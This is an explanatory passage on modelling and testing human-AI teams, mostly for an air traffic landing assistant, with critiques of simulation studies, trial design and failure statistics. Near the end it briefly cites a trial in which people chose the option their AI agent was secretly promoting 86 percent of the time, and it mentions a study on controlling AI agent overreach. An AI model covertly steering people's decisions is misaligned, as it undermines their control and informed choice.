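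### Simpler models of a team

Listing every action takes time, and early in a project designers may only want to know whether an AI teammate is worth building. *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams*, by Langley and MacLellan, proposes a much simpler kind of simulation for this. It uses an extended Petri net, a network of tasks through which tokens move. Each token represents a person or an AI, and each link between tasks has a duration and a probability of success. The simulated agents don't reason, and the model predicts only how long the team takes and how often it fails.

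Even a model this simple can reveal a bottleneck. Langley and MacLellan modelled Dice Adventure, a video game in which three characters each search for an orb and can advance only once all three have found theirs. Suppose a new landing order similarly takes effect only once the controller, the planning controller and the AI have each finished a task, and each has an 80 percent chance of finishing within 30 seconds. If their times are independent, the chance that all three finish within 30 seconds is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

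Langley and MacLellan's second model was of Space Transit, a game in which the player connects stations with train lines and loses if too many passengers are waiting. In the model, an AI connects new stations, sometimes inefficiently, while the person improves the lines. They predict that the team will deliver more passengers than a person alone and keep playing twice as long.

They do not report testing this prediction on real players. The game's rules fix some of the numbers, such as how often stations appear, but the agents' chances of success are assumptions. The agents also don't communicate yet, so the model leaves out the time the person spends finding out what the AI has built. A model of the landing system with the same omission would miss most of the controller's extra work. Such models need few enough resources that a designer can compare many team designs, but the designer should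 treat a predicted doubling as a reason to build a prototype rather than as an expected benefit.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Brahms, a simulation language used at NASA, describes what people actually do, including walking between desks, waiting on the phone and acting on mistaken beliefs, whereas the models so far describe what has to be done. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues used Brahms to study the collision between a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet over Überlingen on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

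Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. About 48 seconds before a predicted collision, it issues a traffic advisory so that pilots can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. They followed the controller. The Boeing's TCAS advisory was to descend, so both aircraft descended.

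*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that international procedures give an active TCAS advisory priority over a controller's instruction, and that the deviation from this rule does not appear in the transcript. To detect it, an analyst has to combine the controller's instruction with the TCAS advisories and the aircraft's movements. A landing simulation should therefore log all three on the same timeline.

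The controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting. Maintenance had degraded the radar and disconnected the phones, and a late arrival at another airport took up his attention. Rungta and colleagues included all of this in the model and varied activity durations at random. They counted a vertical distance of less than 100 feet as a collision. In ten runs, the result depended on when the controller spoke.

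| When the controller told the Tupolev to descend | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the traffic advisory | 3 | TCAS took the Tupolev's descent into account and told the Boeing to climb, so they missed |
| Between the two advisories | 5 | Two collisions, two misses by just over 100 feet and one by more than 200 feet |
| About 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | 2 | The Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing descended, so they missed by more than 600 feet |

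The dangerous period was thus only about 13 seconds long. In *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems*, Clancey (2014) writes that the developers had not seen such sensitivity to timing in two decades of earlier Brahms models. He attributes it to TCAS taking no account of what people are saying and deciding. The landing AI has the same weakness, since it cannot hear the controller's radio calls. Its designers should vary when she speaks, second by second, and look for a similar dangerous period.

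Ten random runs can easily miss an important case, so Rungta and colleagues also used model checking, in which a program systematically works through the possible sequences of events. To keep the number manageable, they tried only the shortest, middle and longest duration of each activity. Each run took about 15 minutes, so varying just six activities would still take 3⁶ = 729 runs and more than a week of computing. About a third of the runs ended in a collision, but the program used the extreme durations as often as the middle ones, so the chance of a collision was not necessarily one in three.

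In the real accident, the controller had finished handing over the late arrival before the first TCAS advisory. This never happened in the ten random runs, but it did happen in the systematic search, and in some of those cases the aircraft still collided. The late arrival was therefore not enough to explain the accident.

Some parts of the model are more realistic than others. The equipment failures and flight paths come from the accident investigation. Because the simulated aircraft descended exactly as the real ones had, a collision was guaranteed if the timing was right. The researchers chose the ranges of durations themselves, and the agents' beliefs always changed in the same way when they received the same information. The researchers also had the Tupolev's crew ignore TCAS when the controller was late, although they acknowledge that nobody knows what the crew would have done.

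The model can also simulate other situations, such as a night when the phones work or both controllers are on duty. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) describes the full version, which was developed from a Brahms version of a Work Models that Compute model. The paper includes a section on the information still needed to refine and validate it. The model is therefore useful for finding out which timings are dangerous, but not for estimating how often they occur.

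### Trust as an equation

Over time, people may trust an AI more as it performs well, give it more authority, and then lose track of what it is doing. System dynamics represents such feedback with equations for changing quantities. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) uses six: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental load.

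In their example, a person and an AI spend an hour assessing whether a planned cyberattack on an air defence network would cause too much harm to civilians. The AI's authority changes according to this equation:

rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The initial rate is therefore 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, which is positive, so the AI gains authority.

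In the simulation, trust and authority rose for about half an hour and then collapsed. The expected military advantage outweighed the expected civilian harm for only 44 percent of the simulated hour, so the model's output was to delay, abandon or replan the attack. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces the behaviour expected from military doctrine, such as withdrawing the AI's authority when uncertainty is high.

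That is weak evidence, because they wrote this behaviour into the equations. The case is hypothetical, and they report no data from real teams to support the starting values or weights. The equations also don't fully match the intended policy that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. With the initial trust and awareness, the AI would gain authority even if uncertainty rose to 1.0, because 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 is greater than zero.

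The printed equation for mental load seems to have a more basic error. It subtracts an amount proportional to the share of work the person still does by hand, so the more manual work she has, the faster her load falls. Maathuis and Cools describe this term as the relief that automation provides, but that relief should shrink as manual work increases. Readers can find such errors only because the equations are published. A project team should check the direction of every effect before looking at any results.

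For the landing system, a model like this could help designers think through slow changes, such as the controller's loss of skill, but without measurements it could not predict how fast they would happen.

### Language models as operators

Teams often fail because of what people say or leave unsaid, but equations and action lists cannot produce a conversation. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate the crews in two nuclear accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Each crew had three operators, each with a role description covering their expertise, duties, rank and typical behaviour under stress. In each round, the software reported what the plant was doing, and the operators then spoke in order of rank.

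The language model also scored the finished conversations on five measures, including how long the crew took to reach a correct diagnosis and how much dissent it suppressed. A run passed if it met all the criteria that Xiao and colleagues derived from the accident's history. For Three Mile Island, 10 of 23 usable runs passed, and another seven produced no usable scores. For Chernobyl, 10 of 19 usable runs passed, and another one was unusable.

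The real crew at Three Mile Island took 138 minutes to find the right diagnosis, and the simulated crews that passed took 134.8 minutes on average. However, a hidden moderator, also a language model, checked the conversation after each round and told any operator who departed from the historical events to change course. In trials without the moderator, the operators diagnosed the problem much too early, so the moderator was responsible for part of the match. Each round also represented about ten minutes, so the simulation cannot measure a delay to within three minutes.

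Xiao and colleagues argue that the moderator stands in for the norms and pressures that constrain real operators. That may be reasonable for reconstructing an accident, but a designer wants to know how a crew would behave with a new display or a different division of authority. There is no record of how that crew behaves for the moderator to steer it towards, and enforcing the old behaviour would hide any improvement.

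The other measures have problems too. The crews suppressed dissent completely in all 42 usable runs, so that measure could not have distinguished a good design from a bad one. Every failed run failed on the rate of incorrect procedures, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to unreliable scoring. The language model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents, and the simulated operators had the real operators' names.

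The timeline, the crew's ranks and the pass criteria come from historical records, while the operators' behaviour comes from the role descriptions, the language model and the moderator. A better test would have no moderator and would use unpublished training sessions, including some in which the crew succeeded. Until someone does that, a landing project could use language models to generate awkward exchanges for an analyst to examine, such as one in which the controller takes a planning controller's "new aircraft fourth" as an order, but it should not use them to estimate how long the controller would take to respond.

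### From perfect agents to realistic ones

A designer can combine the strengths of these approaches by starting with perfect agents and adding human limits one at a time.

1. Run each candidate allocation with perfect agents, and reject any that already require an agent to do two things at once.
2. Add delays, such as the time before the controller next looks at a list.
3. Add errors, such as overlooking an item or forgetting a task after an interruption. Johnson's simulated pilot always returned to an interrupted task, but real pilots sometimes forget.
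4. Let times and errors vary between runs, and run the simulation many times.
5. Change one assumption at a time and report how much the result changes.

Designers may be tempted to skip the fourth step. Stroeve writes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies of airborne collision avoidance systems have simulated large numbers of encounters, but with only limited consideration of sensor errors and variation in pilots' performance.

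The earlier example of one aircraft catching up with another is simple enough to work through by hand. The speed instruction has to go out within 75 seconds. The AI reads the radar within 5 seconds, the controller looks at the AI's list every 60 seconds, and she needs 8 seconds to check the instruction. The problem can arise at any moment between readings and between looks. Suppose also that she overlooks the item 5 percent of the time and then sees it on her next look, and that 10 percent of her checks take 20 seconds because a pilot calls.

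| What the model includes | Instructions sent too late |
|---|---|
| Perfect agents | 0% |
| Delays | 0% |
| Delays and overlooked items | 4.6% |
| Delays, overlooked items and some long checks | 5.9% |

The design passes the first two tests and fails 5.9 percent of the time in the last. The next table starts from that rate and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Instructions sent too late |
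|---|---|
| Half as many long checks | 5.2% |
| Half as many overlooked items | 3.6% |
| She looks every 30 seconds instead of every 60 | 0.1% |

Looking more often helps most because it leaves time for a second look if she overlooks the item at first. But the 0.1 percent holds only if she never overlooks the same item twice. If she has the same 5 percent chance of overlooking it each time, the figure rises to 0.3 percent, while the result for 60-second looks hardly changes. The project should report both figures.

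It should also report the number of runs. If a simulation of 1,000 cases produces 59 late instructions, the model's true rate is probably between about 4.5 and 7.5 percent. Two collisions in ten runs, as in the Brahms study, are compatible with any rate from about 3 to 56 percent. More runs narrow this range but do not correct a wrong assumption. If the model assumes that the controller overlooks 5 percent of items and the real figure is 15 percent, a million runs will give a precise but wrong estimate. The project therefore needs to observe real controllers to measure how often they check the list and how often they overlook something on it.

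## Testing the design with people in simulators

Researchers can make those measurements in a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real controllers handle simulated traffic alongside the AI or a stand-in for it. Reports of such work often call a model or design "validated through simulation". That phrase can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Landing example |
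|---|---|---|
| The model runs as intended | Tests against its specification and against cases worked by hand | The program finds the same 73-second longest delay as the hand calculation |
| The model reproduces known data | Records that nobody used to adjust the model, and a tolerance set in advance | Simulated aircraft follow the paths that real ones flew last month |
| The model predicts new data | A prediction written down before the trial | Controllers send about 5.9 percent of speed instructions too late |
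| The design works better than an alternative | People doing the same work with both designs | Controllers send fewer late instructions with one version of the AI than with the other |

Showing that a program runs as intended is only verification.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) give a good example of reproducing known data. They wanted to test AI controllers in their own simulator, using exercises from the training college of NATS, a British air traffic control company. They fed the simulator the instructions that trainees had given in 46 college sessions and compared the resulting flight paths with the recorded ones. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. Depending on the exercise, between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft stayed within the tolerance that instructors had suggested,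 which was 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. This is good evidence that the simulated aircraft move realistically, but it doesn't show how a controller would behave when working alongside an AI.

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) models a pilot who monitors a calculated signal after something goes wrong, and takes over from the autopilot when the signal reaches a set value. The researchers tested the model by putting people in a flight simulation with such a fault. A comparison between a model and people has to cover the range of responses as well as the average. If a model predicted a takeover after 6 seconds, and people averaged 6 seconds but ranged from 2 to 15, the model would match the average but dangerously underestimate how long the slowest pilots take.

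The landing project can already test its prediction that 5.9 percent of instructions will be late. If controllers were late in 12 of 200 cases, the true rate would probably be between 3.5 and 10 percent, which is consistent with the prediction. If they were late in 30, the model would be wrong. The project could then adjust the model until it produced 15 percent, but it would need new cases to test the adjusted model, because the adjustment would only have reproduced known data.

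### Setting up a trial

Suppose the designers want to know whether the AI should issue speeds or only recommend a sequence. The trial also needs a third condition, in which controllers work without the AI, because people sometimes do worse with AI support than without it, as the National Academies committee points out. Each controller should work under all three conditions, so that differences between people are not mistaken for differences between conditions. Controllers also improve with practice, so the order of the conditions has to vary from one controller to another. There are six possible orders, so 12 controllers would allow two for each order. The traffic should be equally hard in each condition but not identical, because controllers will remember traffic they have already seen.

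Participants should practise before measurement begins. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study of manual, shared and traded control, each participant first completed four practice drives.

Which design performs best can depend on the scenarios tested. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield under several divisions of authority, using simple rules in place of people. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. A landing trial therefore needs light and heavy traffic, an unexpected landing request, and a pilot who accepts a speed but does not fly it. It also needs forced handoffs, so the wind data could fail while the AI is issuing speeds, sometimes in a quiet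 period and sometimes just after an urgent request. Most sessions should contain no failure, because controllers who know one is coming will wait for it.

The participants should be working air traffic controllers. A student can learn to keep dots apart on a screen but lacks the habits from years of handling real traffic that the AI could disrupt. The trial also needs a planning controller and a supervisor, since their messages take up some of the participant's time.

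Practising air traffic controllers can be useful before there is much to test. TADA, a European project, is developing an assistant similar to the basic landing AI for approach controllers and sequence managers. According to *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*, a progress report on the EU research website CORDIS, controllers in the project's workshops wanted nothing beyond decision support for these roles. By August 2025 the project had completed one of three validation exercises, on the operating concept and the requirements. The AI was still in development, so "validation" here referred to an earlier stage than any of the four claims.

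If the AI does not exist yet, a hidden person can play it in what is called a Wizard of Oz study. In *Embodied Supervision* (2024), a human operator played the automation that participants supervised. This lets designers test an idea before paying for software, but the hidden person may perform better than the real AI would. Someone playing the landing AI would hear a pilot refuse a speed and adjust without thinking about it, while the real AI cannot hear the radio. The stand-in should have no headset, see only the AI's data, and follow written rules, and the project should record every departure from those rules.

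Researchers can instead fix the AI's decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to control an AI assistant: the user approves every action, a model reviews every action, or the user writes standing rules beforehand. All participants supervised the same simulated day. The reviewing model made its decisions before the study began, so they could not differ between participants. This makes comparisons fair and would suit a test of approving routine speeds in advance. It works less well for the landing order, because a fixed recommendation stops making sense once the controller moves an aircraft.

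### Measuring the team

A team that is barely coping can still do well on the obvious measures, such as landing times and distances between aircraft. Suppose two teams each land 30 aircraft with no loss of separation, but the controller in the first team has to correct the AI nine times and the controller in the second never has to. The first team will probably fail sooner when traffic increases.

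*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about military teams. The paper, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US government, states that mission outcomes alone cannot identify a team's weaknesses. It sorts measures into three categories, which the right-hand column applies to the landing trial.

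| Category | What it covers | Possible landing measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team can do before it starts | Whether the controller knows what the AI cannot detect; whether each person knows who may stop it |
| Interaction | How the members work together | Time from a handoff request to the first correct speed; aircraft that got speeds from both agents, or from neither |
| Performance | What the team achieves | Smallest distance between aircraft; minutes of delay; late instructions |

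Two of the interaction measures apply directly to handoffs. "Agency shifting" covers how and when roles and control change, and how the team adapts. "Workload transfer" covers tasks that move from some members to others. If the AI hands back speed control, a trial should record both when the controller took over and what she stopped doing to make room for it. Wojton and colleagues also cite research in which intervening in a teammate's work helped up to a point, after which more interventions made the team worse, so a low count of overrides is not good or bad in itself.

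Workload and awareness need their own measures. After a session, people can rate the demands of the work on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. To measure awareness, researchers can pause the simulation, blank the screen and ask an air traffic controller, for example, which aircraft is closest to the one ahead of it. This is more informative than asking how aware she felt, because someone who missed a change doesn't know she missed it.

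Tracking communication can reveal a problem that builds up slowly. The National Academies report describes a study by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates. Over time, the people volunteered less too, and coordination suffered. Comparing the number of unprompted messages in the first and last hours of a simulator session would detect this decline.

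Expert observers can find safety problems that simulator measurements don't show. Carvell and colleagues had NATS instructors grade two AI air traffic controllers, Hawk and Falcon, by the standards used for trainees. Each handled three 30-minute exercises in January 2025. No aircraft lost separation in any of Falcon's exercises, so counting those losses would have shown no problem, but the instructors still failed it on safety. Trainees must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responded late or the wind changed, and Falcon had sometimes relied on things going as predicted. Hawk failed for similar reasons.

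Grades need checking as well. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded sessions, some performed by trainees and some by AI. Their rankings correlated at 0.59 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is far better than chance but too low to rely on one instructor's opinion.

In this test, people examined an AI working alone, so it did not measure how well a controller works with such an AI. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a simple display for controllers to use with the AI, built in the same simulator, but leaves evaluating it with controllers to future work.

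### Fighter pilots in MOHICAN

Some trials are meant to improve a design rather than judge it. PRODEC is a method for doing this, and *The machine as a partner* describes its use in MOHICAN, a French project on virtual assistants for fighter pilots. The name combines "procedural", for experts' accounts of how the work goes, with "declarative", for a description of the functions and resources it requires. The method runs in a cycle:

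1. Analyse the task with experts.
2. Work out which functions people and machines need.
3. Build a prototype.
4. Have people use it in a simulation.
5. Observe what they actually do.
6. Correct the task analysis.
7. Repeat until the results are satisfactory.

In MOHICAN, the analysis produced 21 functions. Three fighter pilots then flew five rounds of simulated missions, each about an hour long, with an assistant that took spoken requests. Hidden people played some of the voice functions, such as command staff. The researchers recorded eye movements, heart rate and flight data, and interviewed the pilots afterwards.

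The first round showed that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, a function the analysis had missed. The developers added it to the next version. Pilots trusted the function when the mission was easy, but their trust fell sharply when the mission became difficult, which an analyst would probably not have predicted from a task diagram.

The paper states that the project validated PRODEC, which is true only in a weak sense. The missions got harder from round to round while the developers upgraded the assistant, so nobody can separate the two effects. If pilots had completed 80 percent of their tasks in both the first and last rounds, the better assistant might have made up for the harder missions, or the pilots might have become better at using the simulator. Testing the old version in the hard missions as well would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Also,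 no team used another design method for comparison. MOHICAN shows that repeated trials with a few experts can find missing functions, which is worth doing early, but it does not show whether PRODEC finds more of them than another method would.

### Four ways to manage a chemical spill

Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, compared alternatives. Their system, HMS-HI, combines three people with five AI agents built on a language model. In a simulated city, each team had 60 minutes to contain several chemical spills and limit casualties.

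In the accept-or-reject condition, the AI agents produced a complete plan, and the human commander could only approve it or send it back. In the shared-authority condition, software proposed who should do each task, and any of the three people could refuse a task, reassign it or take it from an AI. All members worked from one shared record of the situation, and the AI agents had to give reasons and evidence. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each condition.

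| | People only | AI only | Accept or reject | Shared authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated casualties | 185.4 | 240.1 | 112.9 | 31.5 |
| Minutes to contain a spill | 55.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 29.5 |
| Resources sent wrongly | 8.1% | 42.5% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Workload rating | 68.3 | Not applicable | 81.2 | 24.7 |

People reported the heaviest workload in the accept-or-reject condition, even heavier than without AI. They said they had total responsibility but no control, much like the double bind Woods described in 1985.

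Melih and colleagues say they recruited six people with expertise in areas such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics, and interviewed the team after each session. But they leave out much of what a reader would need to check the result. They don't explain how the six people formed teams of three, the order in which participants did the conditions, or whether they faced the same spills repeatedly. If runs took an hour of real time and the six shared them equally, the three conditions with people would have taken each person about 30 hours, long enough to learn a great deal about the simulation. Melih and colleagues report no significance tests or ethics approval, and they call their chart of response times a "placeholder" in the text.

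The 20 runs also involved only six people, who could form just two separate teams of three, so one unusually good commander could have affected many of them.

Even if the numbers are right, they do not establish that sharing authority was what helped, because the full system also had the shared record, the explanations and two more people taking part in decisions. When Melih and colleagues removed one component at a time, casualties rose to 119.5 without explanations and structured feedback, and to 142.8 with a chat log in place of the shared record. Both results were worse than in the accept-or-reject condition. On these figures, being able to override an AI was of little use to people who could not see why it had made a recommendation. This fits the earlier requirement that the landing controller see the data behind each sequence.

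### Giving flights to an AI

The European project CODA tested a handoff more like the one in the running case. Its system predicts an air traffic controller's workload, fatigue and stress, partly from brain activity, and proposes giving some flights to an AI before the controller is overloaded. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports on the final trial, held in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers worked in a realistic simulator, with people playing the pilots.

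The trial used two divisions of authority. At the low level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal to give a flight to the AI. At the high level, the system assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back. Traffic built up gradually, died down gradually, or came in two sudden peaks.

Bonelli reports better awareness and vigilance, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. Real controllers therefore had the kind of extra work that the simulations of authority-responsibility mismatches had predicted.

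A trial with four people can show that controllers are able to work this way, but it cannot measure the benefit precisely. The presentation gives neither figures for the improvements nor the baseline used for comparison. It also does not report results separately for the two levels of autonomy, the information a designer choosing between them would most want. A later CODA paper, *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026), limits its scheme to non-critical support tasks and sets out explicit "authority contracts" for delegating them.

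### How many trials a rare failure needs

A trial can easily miss a dangerous handoff failure altogether. If a handoff fails once in 100 times, the chance that one handoff succeeds is 0.99, and the chance that 30 independent handoffs all succeed is

0.99³⁰ = 0.74.

So about three trials in four would end with a perfect record. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect record of n successes rules out only failure rates above roughly 3 ÷ n.

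| Handoffs without a failure | Chance of this if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 22% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |

The last column uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the shortcut overestimates the limit when n is small. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The handoffs also have to be independent, which repeated handoffs by the same person are not. If one controller in ten misunderstands the takeover screen and fails 10 percent of the time, while the others never fail, the overall failure rate is still 1 in 100. But if ten controllers do 30 handoffs each, the chance of seeing no failures in all 300 is about 37 percent, compared with 5 percent if the handoffs were independent, mainly because the trial may not include anyone who misunderstands the screen. Testing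 more controllers would lower that chance far more than adding handoffs by the same ten.

Running 300 handoffs at three an hour takes 100 hours of simulation, and a controller who gets a failure every 20 minutes will soon expect the next one. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 handoffs fail, the project would need about 30,000 successful handoffs in a row.

Measuring how long handoffs take requires fewer simulator runs than counting rare failures, because every handoff has a duration, even if it succeeds. Suppose the time from request to first correct speed averages 18 seconds over 30 handoffs, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the limit is 30 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, 0.8 percent of handoffs will take too long. But a few people usually take much longer than the rest, and a skewed curve (lognormal) with the same average and spread gives 2.2 percent. Thirty handoffs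 are too few to tell which curve fits. The estimate can show that a limit is too tight, but not that a handoff is safe. For very rare failures, the project has to rely more on removing the hazard, for example by making the AI keep control until the controller confirms that she has it.

### Why a good result may not last

Volunteers in a simulator know they are being watched, and they check the AI more carefully than they might in ordinary work. The planted errors suggested earlier would better show how well people check, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for staff who approve the decisions of AI agents. It also cites a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. To judge the agent's influence, one would also need to know how often people choose that option without the agent. The figure is still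 a warning that an AI can largely determine a choice even when a person makes the final decision.

Sessions are usually short. The MOHICAN missions lasted about an hour, which Melih and colleagues acknowledge was too short to test how people and AI adapt to each other over months. An hour is also too short for boredom or loss of skill to appear. Short sessions can also make a design look worse than it is, which may have happened with CODA because its controllers were still learning. A project could bring some of the same controllers back after they have used the AI in training for three months.

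Failures are also less surprising in a trial than at work, and only the first is a real surprise. In the driving studies, people took over about a second faster the second time. The project should report each controller's first handoff separately. With 12 controllers, that gives only 12 first handoffs, so the trial needs more people rather than longer sessions.

A simulator may also leave out the conditions that would make the AI fail. The eye-disease system mentioned at the beginning matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The National Academies committee distinguishes uncertainty about people and surroundings from an AI's "blind spots", and warns that a testbed without real-world uncertainty will miss an essential part of the problem. Feeding recorded radar data, including its gaps and errors, into the landing simulator would add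 some of that uncertainty.

Finally, the developer may change the AI after the test. Hawk, one of the two AI controllers that NATS instructors graded, failed in all four areas in January 2025. After its developers revised it, it passed in three in August but still failed in safety. A revision can also make an AI worse, or different from what its users have learned to expect. The National Academies committee therefore calls for user testing before each software update, particularly if the update changes what people see or how the system behaves. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, similarly want the US Defense Department to treat testing as a continuing process.

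Repeating a 12-person trial for every update would be impractical. A simpler routine is to store a few hundred traffic situations, run the old and new versions on all of them, and bring controllers back if the recommendations differ in ways they would notice. Testbeds with interchangeable parts make this easier. In *AIRHILT* (2025), a simulator for pilots and controllers, researchers can swap the speech recognition or the language model while keeping the same scenarios.

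### Judging a published claim

A reader can examine a claim of validation with eight questions. The answers here are for CODA's final trial, as Bonelli presents it.

| Question | CODA's final trial |
|---|---|
| Which of the four claims is it? | That the design is feasible, and that it improves on something |
| What was the comparison? | Not stated |
| Who did the human part of the work? | Four air traffic controllers |
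| What played the AI? | A prototype that could allocate whole flights but not separate tasks |
| Did anything fail without warning? | Traffic surged, but the scenarios list no AI failure |
| How many independent observations were there, and how uncertain is the result? | Four people, with no margins of error |
| Which results were disappointing? | Workload did not change significantly, and predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate than those of workload and fatigue |
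| Is the tested version the one people will use? | No, the project is at an early research stage |

Any summary of results may leave out the disappointing ones. CODA's announcement of its final validation results lists workload among the improvements, but Bonelli reports no significant change in workload in the final trial. The announcement also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, so the improvement may have come from one of those. An air traffic organisation that wanted the system mainly to reduce workload would need to find out where the improvement came from.
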